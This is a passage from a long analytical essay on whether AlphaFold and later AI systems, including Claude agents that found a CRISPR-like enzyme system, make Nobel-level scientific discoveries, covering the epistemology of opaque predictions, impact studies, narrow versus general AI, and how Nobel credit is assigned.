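Three claims about AlphaFold cannot all be true: an untested structure it predicts is knowledge, such knowledge requires a known theory behind it, and a principle no human can get at is not knowledge. Nobody has a general theory of how proteins fold, so the only candidate is whatever principle the network has learned, and no human can get at that principle.

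Zakharova defends the claim that AlphaFold produces knowledge by pointing out that scientists build on structures from its database, often without checking them first. If they have good reason to trust the database, she argues, a label such as "quasi-knowledge" would make no practical difference. She adds that science has accepted untested predictions before. Physicists worked for decades on the basis that black holes exist before the first image of one was published in 2019.

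Her examples also support the demand for a theory. Astronomers know that Halley's comet will return in 2061 because they know the laws of its motion. She thinks a good track record is not enough. Someone who knows that only one lottery ticket in a million wins still does not know that a particular ticket will lose. If a guru kept correctly predicting which future discoveries would deserve a Nobel Prize, we would not treat the predictions as discoveries or give the guru the prize.

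Zakharova therefore holds that scientific knowledge can be strongly opaque. She draws on the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that scientific knowledge belongs to science as a whole and not to the minds of individual scientists. On his account, a result counts as knowledge if it can be stated as a claim, if science has ways of filtering out false results of that kind, and if other research can build on it. A paper in a library would therefore remain part of scientific knowledge even if nobody alive remembered its contents. Zakharova extends this account to a principle that no human could ever read.

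This is a lot to accept, and the argument also assumes that AlphaFold contains a general principle of protein folding, which Zakharova grants for the sake of argument. AlphaFold may not contain one. Even if the Academy is right about what the network has learned about energy, that would be only part of such a principle. AlphaFold2 also relies heavily on related sequences, whereas a protein in a cell folds without them.

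It seems easier to give up the demand for a theory. In *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025), a later version of the paper, Zakharova considers the reply that scientists often trust instruments they do not understand. She answers that the makers of an instrument normally build known theory into it, and that AlphaFold's makers had no theory of folding to build in. But sailors steered by magnetic compasses for centuries before anyone could explain them. They knew which way was north because people had checked compasses against the stars, and the blind tests checked AlphaFold in much the same way.

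The compass example also supports part of her lottery argument. In many places a needle points some way off true north, and a sailor who had checked it only at home would not know how far off it was elsewhere. AlphaFold's track record likewise covers some claims better than others. The overall shape it predicts for a protein with high confidence scores is usually right, so it is reasonable to say that science knows that shape. The predicted position of one side chain in a drug's binding pocket is less likely to be right, and it is better to call it a hypothesis until someone tests it.

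Tech Policy Press' *The Silicon Illusion* argues against Zakharova that experimenters could never verify even a fraction of the 200 million structures, since a single protein can take years. But a sample is enough to judge how reliable the predictions are, and experimenters have compared thousands of them with real structures. The objection is stronger for kinds of protein that experimenters rarely manage to study, because the sample contains few of them.

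Other philosophers worry about trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, starts from the widely held view that scientists who cannot check a colleague's work must be able to trust the colleague, and that only someone who can be held accountable deserves such trust. With a neural network, there may be nobody who understands everything it learned in training and could answer for it. *Of Opaque Oracles* offers AlphaFold2 as a counterexample, in which scientists can rely on an opaque system without that kind of trust. This seems right for AlphaFold, because biologists can look at its test results instead, but it would be harder to defend for a system whose answers nobody could check against anything.

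In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) observed that philosophers were pessimistic about opaque networks while scientists were making breakthroughs with them. He thinks philosophers should look at which part of the research a network is used for. If it only suggests what to test, its opacity matters much less, because the test provides the justification.

The 2024 committee rewarded the ability to predict protein structures, which the contest had tested against experiments. It did not need to decide whether science knows the shape of each protein in the database. AlphaFold's opacity is therefore less of a problem for the prize than for the claim that the untested structures are millions of separate discoveries.

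### Prediction without understanding

A tested prediction may still leave scientists without an explanation. In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) imagine an oracle that correctly predicts the outcome of every experiment. It would transform technology, but they think scientists would remain dissatisfied, because scientists want to understand how the predictions come about.

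Krenn and colleagues take their definition of understanding from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks, who hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it whose characteristic consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. The designers' rule about oily and charged residues is a modest example. Someone who knows it can see, without running a program, that putting a charged residue in the middle of a protein will probably cause trouble. AlphaFold2 supplies coordinates but no such rule, and Krenn and colleagues call it a black box and an oracle that does not directly provide new understanding.

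Krenn and colleagues distinguish three ways a computer could contribute to scientific understanding. It could act as a microscope, giving scientists information that experiments cannot yet provide, or as a source of surprising ideas. In both cases, people use the computer's output to develop the understanding themselves. The computer could also be an "agent of understanding" that grasps a new idea itself and applies it elsewhere. Krenn and colleagues surveyed dozens of scientists and searched the literature but found no example of such an agent.

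They also suggest a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a scientific theory to a human student, and a referee then questions both separately. If the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better, the teacher understands the theory. AlphaFold2 could not take this test, since it cannot explain anything. A modern language model could at least take part, which shows how much the field has changed since 2022.

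AlphaFold's results may still be discoveries. Krenn and colleagues discuss AlphaFold under the heading "Beyond Discovery", next to an imaginary material that would revolutionise batteries although chemists could not apply its principles to anything else. They call finding such a material a game-changing discovery. Physicists have made real discoveries that they could not explain at the time. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found in 1911 that mercury loses all electrical resistance when it is cold enough, and he won a Nobel Prize two years later. Physicists had no satisfactory explanation for the effect until 1957.

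Some scientists are less troubled by AI that gives answers without understanding. In *A panel discussion on AI for science*, the materials scientist David Srolovitz said he used to think of AI as anti-scientific for this reason, but changed his mind when he saw that a large number of trustworthy answers can give theorists hints. *Speculative Exploration on the Concept of Artificial Agents Conducting Autonomous Research* (2023) questions whether a machine must understand something itself to bring people new understanding, though the machine would have to be able to communicate what it had found. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice*, by contrast, insists that human understanding must remain a core goal, while accepting that AlphaFold is helping basic science.

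Nordén's criterion is easier to meet than Krenn and colleagues', because he asks only that a discovery make further understanding possible. Whether AlphaFold has done so depends on what scientists have since found out.

### How many scientists use it

Hassabis put the number of users at more than 2 million in his Nobel lecture. Fortune's *We're creating cutting-edge AI science tools for Google DeepMind* later gave a figure of over 3 million researchers in more than 190 countries, over a third of them in low- and middle-income countries. Its examples include research on a soybean disease in India. These figures come from the company, and they include people who looked up a single protein once.

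Citations give a better idea of how the program has spread. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, found nearly 41,000 papers that directly cite one of the three main AlphaFold2 papers. About 68% of the direct citations concerned methods and not just background. They found about 640,000 more papers that connect to the main three through a chain of citations, though a paper several steps down a chain may not draw on AlphaFold at all.

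### What difference it has made

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also tried to measure benefits by comparing researchers who built on AlphaFold2 with others in structural biology, matched on their earlier careers. The AlphaFold group submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank, but published only 2.5% more papers. Papers that built on AlphaFold2 received 28.9% more citations than ordinary work in the field, about the same advantage as papers that built on other recent advances. The AlphaFold2 papers were also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles.

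Google DeepMind supported this study, although *Impacts of AI in science* states that the Innovation Growth Lab kept full control of the methods and the report. Selection is a more serious problem than funding, because energetic researchers with good equipment may take up a new tool sooner and would have produced more structures anyway. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, and that researchers can cite AlphaFold without relying on it.

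Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, looked at the whole field instead of comparing users with non-users. They counted experimental structures from 2017 to early 2024 and found that the rate hardly changed after DeepMind released the first predictions in July 2021. This is hard to reconcile with a large boost to everyone who used the program. The simplest explanation is that the researchers who adopted AlphaFold were already the most productive, although users may instead have produced more while others produced less.

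Although the total stayed steady, crystallographers use AlphaFold's predictions as starting models, especially for proteins that have no close relative with a known structure. Researchers named a starting model for some crystal structures of such proteins, and by the end of Hill and Stein's data, over half of those structures had used an AlphaFold prediction.

Hill and Stein's strongest evidence comes from a natural experiment. When AlphaFold's predictions were released in 2021, they added little for proteins that already had experimental structures, but for other proteins they were often the first structures anyone had seen. They followed about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and compared how fast research on the two groups grew, leaving out papers that only reported structures. Hill and Stein compared growth rates because the proteins with experimental structures started with roughly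 ten times as many papers. After the release, basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on the solved ones.

Since scientists could not choose which proteins already had structures in 2021, this design handles the selection problem much better than a comparison of users with non-users. But it measures only a relative change, so if a biologist dropped a familiar protein to study an unfamiliar one, the gap would shift without any increase in research overall. The result is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what scientists study, but weaker evidence that it made science as a whole more productive.

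*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar change of direction in 245,396 structures from the Protein Data Bank. It counted a structure as novel if nobody had previously deposited one for a closely similar protein. The share of novel structures had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. The fall stopped after AlphaFold2's release, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than it would have been if the earlier trend had continued.

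Sun and colleagues found that the change was concentrated in proteins for which AlphaFold gives confident predictions, and that papers that did not cite AlphaFold showed no such break. These findings make it less likely that something else stopped the fall at about the same time. They also found that, among papers that use structures without producing them, the share studying genes with no experimental structure was 5.6 percentage points above its earlier trend by 2025. Papers that did not use structures showed no comparable rise.

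The evidence that AlphaFold has affected medicine is much weaker, and it doesn't support claims that AlphaFold has already transformed the field. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, an early step in finding a drug. They found no shift in the three years after the release towards proteins that had gained their first structure. The data are noisy, and drug companies keep many tests secret, so they could have missed a modest effect. Drugs also commonly take 10 to 15 years to develop.

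The committee had none of these studies when it made its decision in 2024, but they largely support that decision on Nordén's criteria. Scientists find AlphaFold useful, and its clearest measured impact so far is on the direction of basic research. This is enough to call the ability to predict structures, or the database as a whole, significant, but not any single predicted structure.

Hill and Stein describe a good example of AlphaFold leading to new understanding, from the biochemist Andrea Pauli's group, which studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. The group had found an egg protein, Bouncer, that fertilisation requires, but did not know how Bouncer recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied a structure for Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction, which led the researchers to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins join together and bind to Bouncer. They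 confirmed this by experiment in 2024.

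## What a narrow system's success shows about general ability

Pauli's group used a predicted structure to form a hypothesis about fertilisation and then tested it in the laboratory. AlphaFold2 is a narrow system built to predict protein structures, and it could not have planned the experiment or read a paper about zebrafish. Forecasters of the automation of science want to know whether machines can make discoveries on many kinds of problem, and AlphaFold's success is weaker evidence that they can than a Nobel Prize might suggest.

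### Grading performance and breadth separately

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed grading AI systems on performance and generality separately. Their framework, like AlphaFold, came from Google DeepMind. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so a program that writes English is compared only with people who are literate in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given standard. The table shows their levels and some of their examples.

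| Level | Standard | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and similar chatbots of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Smart speakers | None yet |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None yet |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo | None yet |
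| 5, Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

Morris and colleagues call a system "general" if it can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They rate a general system at a given level only if it reaches that level on most of those tasks. The chatbots of September 2023 could write short essays at the Competent level, but they rated these chatbots Emerging because most of their other abilities were weaker. Those chatbots are now far out of date, but the grid is still useful for classifying AlphaFold.

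AlphaFold has the highest rating for performance because it predicts a protein's structure from its sequence better than the world's top scientists can. That comparison covers only prediction, and an experimenter who has a good crystal of the protein usually gets a more accurate structure. Stockfish, a chess program, has the same rating, so the rating doesn't measure how important a task is. AlphaFold's significance depends as much on the task people gave it as on how well it performs.

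*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that Morris and colleagues treat a system as simply narrow or general. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five levels of generality instead, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Their objection is fair, because AlphaFold3 handles DNA, RNA and drugs as well as proteins and so is somewhat broader than AlphaFold2, yet both are narrow on Morris and colleagues' grid. A finer scale would still place AlphaFold2 at or near the bottom.

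The top of the scale is harder to measure. Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks, or how many, a general system must master. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says that existing tests still do not cover the full range of human cognition.

Morris and colleagues also have a separate scale for autonomy, from 0 to 5, and their example for level 4 is the use of AI to advance scientific discoveries such as protein folding. At that level, the AI drives the work while a person gives guidance or performs subtasks. But scientists who use AlphaFold2 choose the protein and decide what to do with the structure. That fits level 2 much better, where the AI plays a substantial part but only when a person calls on it. Their argument allows for this, because they write that greater ability makes more autonomy possible without requiring it.

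### Problems that suit a machine

Hassabis looks for problems with a huge number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a good simulator. These conditions help explain how a narrow system could achieve so much.

Protein structure easily meets the first two. The number of possible shapes is enormous, but each one is a list of coordinates, so programmers know in advance what form an answer will take. A computer can score an answer quickly enough to do it millions of times during training.

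Proteins meet the third condition through data alone. Go has a perfect simulator because its rules let a program play against itself as often as its makers like. No folding simulator was fast enough for large proteins, so AlphaFold2 depended on the structures in the archive.

AlphaFold2's difficulties with moving proteins and mutations arise mostly where these conditions fail. The archive contains much less data on movement than on fixed structures, and the training did not measure stability.

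Some Nobel-winning discoveries do not meet the conditions at all. In November 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, was studying cathode rays, streams of particles in a nearly airless glass tube. He had covered the tube with black cardboard, yet a chemically coated screen some distance away glowed when the tube was running. Cathode rays could not travel that far through air, so something else had to be reaching the screen. Röntgen spent the next few weeks finding out what the unknown rays could pass through. He called them X-rays, and in 1901 he won the first Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering them.

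Röntgen had no large set of possible answers to search, because nobody had asked the question, and he had no measure of success. A program trained to predict the behaviour of cathode rays would not have been rewarded for examining a screen across the room. Nobody had an archive of X-ray observations, and physicists could only have built a simulator from the physics they knew in 1895. That physics did not include X-rays, so no search inside the simulator could have found them.

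A machine programmed to look for anything unexpected would need a way to tell which results mattered, because laboratories produce unexpected readings all the time, mostly from faulty equipment. But Krenn and Champion could not yet explain even what makes a research idea interesting.

Unlike Röntgen, Yamanaka had a well-defined goal, which was to turn one kind of cell into another, although each test took a slow experiment. Many other prizewinning discoveries probably meet some of Hassabis's conditions and fail others. AlphaFold's success is evidence about problems that meet all of them, and Hassabis chose protein structure because it met them all.

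### From a Nobel-level result to a Nobel-level scientist

AlphaFold is not good at most parts of research, even if we grant that it made a Nobel-level discovery. Such a discovery therefore doesn't show that an AI system has broad research ability, even if it would show this about a person.

Inferring general ability from one great discovery works fairly well for people, because a scientist has to learn a field, find a problem, choose a method, notice mistakes and persuade colleagues. Someone who has done all this once could probably do it again. The inference is weaker for a program, because people can build it to do just one part of the work and do the rest themselves, as DeepMind did with AlphaFold.

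A forecaster can express this with the usual rule for updating on evidence:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the system is general) ÷ P(result if the system is narrow)

Suppose a forecaster puts the odds that a new AI system is general at 1 to 10, then learns only that it has made a prizeworthy discovery. If a general system was twice as likely as a narrow one to make this discovery, the odds rise to only 2 to 10. If it was 50 times as likely, they rise to 5 to 1. These numbers are invented, but they show why the kind of problem matters. A narrow system has a reasonable chance on a problem that meets all of Hassabis's conditions and hardly any on a problem like Röntgen's. If an AI system made an unexpected discovery like his, that would be much stronger evidence of general ability than AlphaFold is.

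*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses AlphaFold more carefully, as evidence that an AI system can outperform the most capable scientists at a particular task. It illustrates the trend towards more general systems with OpenAI's language model o1 instead.

AlphaFold offers some evidence that the methods behind it are general. DeepMind used neural networks for Go and then for proteins, and language models use the same attention method as AlphaFold2. But each program did only the task it was built for. Researchers moved from Go to proteins by designing a new program, which they later redesigned to handle drugs and DNA.

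### Many narrow systems together

The best reply is that science may not need a general system. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) observes that many narrow systems already do their assigned tasks better than people, and far faster and more cheaply. If researchers had such systems for protein structures, new materials, experimental design and other tasks, science could speed up enormously even though each system covered only a small part of it. A forecaster who waited for a general system would miss that speedup.

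How far this could go depends on how much of the work the programs cover. Suppose that finding structures takes a fifth of the time in a research project. A program that makes this step instant lets the same researchers finish 1.25 times as many projects. More generally, if programs make a share p of the work s times faster, then:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [ (1 − p) + p ÷ s ]

Even infinitely fast programs would have to do 90% of the work to make research ten times faster. This calculation assumes that scientists keep doing the same projects, but a good tool also makes new ones possible. AlphaFold predicted 200 million protein structures, which no laboratory would have tried to find by experiment.

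AlphaFold's record partly supports the reply, because a system that does only one thing affected a whole field. It gave biologists a structure for almost every known protein, and Hill and Stein found that basic research then grew faster on proteins that had lacked one.

The record also shows the limits we would expect from the formula. Experimenters kept producing new structures at almost the same rate, and Hill and Stein found no shift in early drug testing. Finding a structure is one step among many, and the other steps take as long as before. New narrow systems also take a long time to develop, because each needs its own data and measure of success. Scientists took about half a century to build the protein archive, and few other fields have anything like it.

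Someone also has to make narrow programs work together. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that using specialist protein-design programs still typically takes experts days or weeks of laborious work. The experts choose the programs, pass results between them and decide which designs to keep. Anthropic gave this job to Claude, its large language model, and asked it to design binders, which are small proteins that latch on to particular target proteins. Designing binders is an early step in making some drugs.

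Claude received a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words), access to the specialist programs and either 24 or 48 hours. Anthropic's staff gave it no scientific guidance after that. Claude decided where on each target to attach a binder, used several programs to generate designs, and screened the results. Two outside companies made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets. Depending on the setup, 22% to 35% of the designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. The comparison is rough, because the typical figure comes from a public database of other people's projects, and most of the 15 targets were already well studied.

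Adaptyv Bio, one of the companies that tested the designs, concluded that Claude was at least as good as an expert at running protein design tools. Some of these tools predict the structure of a protein together with whatever it binds, as AlphaFold3 does. Claude, a general-purpose system, had taken over the work people used to do between using one narrow tool and the next.

General-purpose systems also depend on narrow tools. Anthropic describes a test in which several AI agents had to collect virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models made too many mistakes to build a reliable dataset, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added a simple program that retrieves the sequences in a fixed way. The narrow-systems reply is therefore right that specialised programs can do much of the calculation. It is less convincing as an argument that science does not need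 general ability, because people or a general-purpose system must still decide which calculations to do.

### General-purpose systems in research

General-purpose systems have improved very quickly at research. The agents that Doug Downey's group tested completed a whole research project only about 1% of the time. By August 2026, Claude was designing binders, and another version of Claude was analysing chemical samples. Anthropic gave that version the raw files from two laboratory instruments and a short request in plain language. It analysed both sets of files within 23 minutes and put the sample's purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also proposed a follow-up test that the laboratory had independently run.

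AlphaFold2 could not attempt any of this, although Claude needs specialist programs to predict structures. Jonah Cool of Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AlphaFold's achievement was "incredible" but that his company had a different aim, which was for AI to work with research teams "across the scientific process". Routine analysis is still far from a Nobel-level discovery, but in September Anthropic claimed something closer to one.

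### The enzyme system that Claude agents found

In spring 2026 Anthropic set up a biology research group with its own laboratory. The group's first result appeared on 23 September in Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). CRISPR is a bacterial defence against viruses that scientists have turned into a tool for editing genes. It includes a run of repeated DNA, called an array, that stores short guide sequences. These guides direct an enzyme to cut matching DNA.

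In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why they used a language model to search DNA databases. Biologists usually do this with programs that collect the relatives of a known enzyme and sort them by features chosen in advance. These programs miss any unusual feature that their designers did not think to include. A human expert might notice it, but no expert can read billions of sequences. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model could notice unusual features on that scale.

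The team chose reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA and that bacteria often use against viruses. In *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, Constantin (2026) reports that the team gave Claude a single instruction, to find new systems of this kind in a database of 1.9 billion groups of proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work while another reviewed it, and the agents could open new tasks. The agents ran for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input. They collected about 200,000 groups of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of proteins that might work with them, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

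The result Anthropic announced came from a side path in this search. While reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme, one agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. This is a little like Röntgen noticing his screen, since nobody had told the agent to look for repeats. But the agent was already looking for unusual systems, so an oddity was much closer to what it had been asked to find.

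The system has three parts: an already known reverse transcriptase, a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The researchers named it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists then found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNA molecules. In published data on one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which suggests that they are useful to it.

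Nobody yet knows what that is. The researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs, and there is no evidence that ART can edit genes. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing", while Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota considered the results preliminary.

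Some biologists doubted that ART was a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes a widely shared post in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports him. Japanese biologists described its odd repeats in 1987, but the 2020 chemistry prize went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna for turning the system into a gene-editing method. Still, somebody had to notice the repeats first, and ART could turn out to be important too, though nobody knows yet.

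### Who guided the agents

Anthropic wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, also treated the work as a major advance because the AI had done it mostly on its own. But according to Recul, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that such systems do "grunt work" very well if specialists direct them. He also pointed out that senior molecular biologists made up two-thirds of the paper's six authors.

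Both descriptions fit parts of the work. People chose the enzyme family and the database, wrote the instruction, read the reports and did the laboratory experiments. The experts' knowledge probably mattered most in choosing where to look, because reverse transcriptases were already a promising place to find something new. Within the search, the agents set their own tasks and decided what to follow up. On Kitano's scale this is roughly a semi-autonomous system, well above AlphaFold2.

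Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, raised a more serious doubt. In *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026), he says he described the system in 2022 and shared the data with Claude. He had used the model extensively during his doctorate, and his private account contained drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems. He told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding". *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story in the Irish Times, also covered this claim.

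Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and he says he cannot prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic denies that it learned from his conversations, and told the New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

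Because Mestre's work is unpublished, outsiders cannot yet compare the two findings. If he is right that they match, Claude's result is less new than Anthropic thought, whether or not Claude had seen his work. Whether Claude had seen it matters more for judging what the agents can do. Independently repeating an expert's unpublished finding shows real ability, much as rediscovering general relativity would in Hassabis's test, and far more of it than repeating an answer learned beforehand.

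Yoon and colleagues offer some evidence that the agent did not rely on memory. The session records show it recognising the repeats in the DNA itself, and the researchers traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agent would therefore plausibly have noticed the pattern without having seen it before. But the evidence comes from the company whose claim is in dispute, and it does not rule out that something in the training data made the agent more likely to look there.

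### Proofs in mathematics

AI has produced results of much clearer importance in mathematics. Besides the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs in November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year so far in his field. On 2 December, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. A team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, Radar Digital reported.

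None of these results could win a Nobel Prize, because there isn't one for mathematics. Mathematics also suits machines in the way Hassabis describes. The number of possible arguments is huge, but a computer can check a proof once someone has written it in a suitable formal language. Anthropic made a similar point in August, observing that most discoveries made with AI had come in areas where people can verify a result relatively quickly. A proof therefore tells us less than it first appears to about whether the same system could make discoveries in a laboratory, where one test may take weeks.

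Even in mathematics, people disagree about importance and credit. OpenAI announced in September that its agents had solved a million-dollar problem. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, Scientific American then asked whether this was the problem mathematicians really cared about, and one mathematician accused the models of using his work without credit.

### Significance without autonomy, and autonomy without settled significance

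AlphaFold's importance is well established by a Nobel Prize and years of use, but the program works on one kind of problem and makes no decisions about the research. The Claude agents made many more of those decisions, and the model behind them can work in many fields, but nobody knows whether ART matters. The best mathematical proofs from general-purpose systems are undoubtedly important, but the Nobel Prize does not cover mathematics.

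ART could move closer to a Nobel-level discovery if biologists found that it did something as useful as CRISPR does. Forecasters would then have trouble deciding who made the discovery and when. The agent noticed the repeats in September 2026 at the latest, but if people later worked out what the repeats were for, Harrington would presumably credit those people with the real discovery.

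## Why the credit went to two people

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences chose Hassabis and Jumper as laureates for AlphaFold. Their selection is weak evidence that people made the discovery, because the prize's rules left the Academy little room to choose differently. The Academy also did not have to decide how much of the discovery a machine had made.

### The rules of the prize

Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, a prize can reward one work or two, with half the money for each. Two or three people can share the credit for a work, but no more than three can share a prize. Nobel's heirs had insisted on a similar limit in 1898, when they gave up their claims to his estate on condition that no prize be divided into more than three.

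A person who has died cannot be chosen for a Nobel Prize, but someone who dies after the announcement keeps it. The Local's *Posthumous awards* mentions two earlier exceptions, the poet Erik Axel Karlfeldt in 1931 and Dag Hammarskjöld, the United Nations secretary general, in 1961. In 2011 the medicine committee chose Ralph Steinman without knowing that he had died three days before, and the foundation let the award stand.

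Each awarding body decides whether its prize can go to an institution. This rule already appears in the summary of the rules in an early handbook, Project Runeberg's *Sweden*. The Academy's own regulations, *Statutes for the prizes awarded by the Royal Academy of Sciences*, leave the question open. The written rules therefore did not stop the Academy from naming DeepMind as a laureate.

The committees are much stricter in practice. By the end of 2023 they had awarded 346 prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine: 150 to one person, 92 to two and 104 to three. None had gone to an institution, although the peace prize had gone to organisations 30 times. Scientific American's *How Does Sharing a Nobel Prize Work?* traces part of the difficulty to a change of wording. Nobel's will refers to the "person" who made a discovery, while the statutes refer to the "work", and large groups now produce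 much of the work that wins.

A program is neither a person nor an institution. Even if the Academy had broken with its practice and named DeepMind, it would have credited a company and not AlphaFold.

Baker won half of the 2024 prize and took one of the three places allowed, so at most two people could win for AlphaFold. The rule against posthumous awards hardly mattered because the work was so recent.

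### Nineteen equal contributors

The 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 has 34 authors, and a footnote states that 19 of them, including Hassabis and Jumper, "contributed equally". After the announcement, Michael Hoffman pointed out on Bluesky that the other 17 had won nothing. NeuroDojo's *“Equal contribution” statements don’t mean much* (2024), a blog post, explains the committee's choice by one line in the paper's contribution statement, "J.J. and D.H. led the research", and draws the conclusion in its title. A kinder reading is that the 19 did comparable amounts of work and the committee rewarded leadership.

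In the rest of the statement, Jumper and colleagues describe each author's role in more detail. They credit four people with conceiving the AlphaFold project, and Jumper, who joined DeepMind later, is not one of them. The table compares him with those four.

| Author | Led the research | Conceived the project | Conceived predicting coordinates directly | Developed the network | Among the 19 equal contributors | Filed for patents on the method |
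|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Jumper | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Demis Hassabis | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Richard Evans | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Andrew Senior | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Of the people left out, Evans probably has the strongest claim. He also worked on the data systems and helped write the paper, so the statement lists him under more headings than either laureate. He is missing only from the lines about technical support and about leading and managing the research. Senior was the first author of the paper on the original AlphaFold and helped conceive both the project and the central idea of the redesign, yet he is not even one of the 19.

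The program also depended on the work of several others. Alexander Pritzel, Michael Figurnov, Olaf Ronneberger and Anna Potapenko helped develop the network and write the paper. Tim Green led the technical platform. Kathryn Tunyasuvunakool worked on the data and was first author of the companion paper on human proteins. Martin Steinegger, the only author from outside DeepMind, created the BFD database of protein sequences. The list of authors does not include the experimenters who filled the Protein Data Bank, the organisers of CASP, or the researchers who worked out how to infer contacts from related sequences.

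### For and against rewarding the head of the company

Google DeepMind's announcement of the award (2024) identified Hassabis as co-founder and chief executive and Jumper as director. Hardly anyone would dispute Jumper's place, since he led the team and helped design the network. Hassabis's place is more debatable, because the statement does not list him among the 13 people who developed the network and its training.

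The case for crediting Hassabis rests on his decisions to work on proteins, abandon the first AlphaFold and put Jumper in charge of its replacement. A team leader without his authority might not have been able to keep so many people working on the new system while it was still worse than the old one. The Scientist's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry for Work on Proteins* also describes him and Jumper as leading the second program together.

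An earlier jury had also chosen the two men, giving them the 2023 Albert Lasker Basic Medical Research Award. Sosnick (2023), in *AlphaFold developers Demis Hassabis and John Jumper share the 2023 Albert Lasker*, wrote that they ran the team that developed AlphaFold. Rothman, writing about the same award, also credited "their coworkers". The two juries' agreement adds only a little to the case, because both could read the same contribution statement and the Nobel committee knew whom the Lasker jury had picked.

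The case against Hassabis starts with that statement about who led the research, which is partly his own account because he helped write the paper. He also led everything else at DeepMind. If running the company were enough to earn credit, he would have a claim to every discovery its staff make, and the prize would go to whoever can pay for the best researchers and the most computers.

On balance, Hassabis has a good claim to a share of the prize, because he made decisions about this project as well as the company's budget. But his claim rests on directing the work, so accepting it means accepting that a chemistry laureate need not have designed the network, let alone worked out a protein structure.

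### The pulsar prize of 1974

The Academy had rewarded the direction of research before, in a case that is still controversial. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell (later Bell Burnell), a doctoral student at Cambridge, was watching the output of a new radio telescope that she had helped to build. In *Little Green Men, White Dwarfs or Pulsars?* (Bell Burnell, 1979), she recalls putting up more than a thousand posts and stringing more than 2,000 aerials between them. A pen recorded the signal on a paper chart, and she noticed some "scruff" on it that did not look like the rest of the sky.

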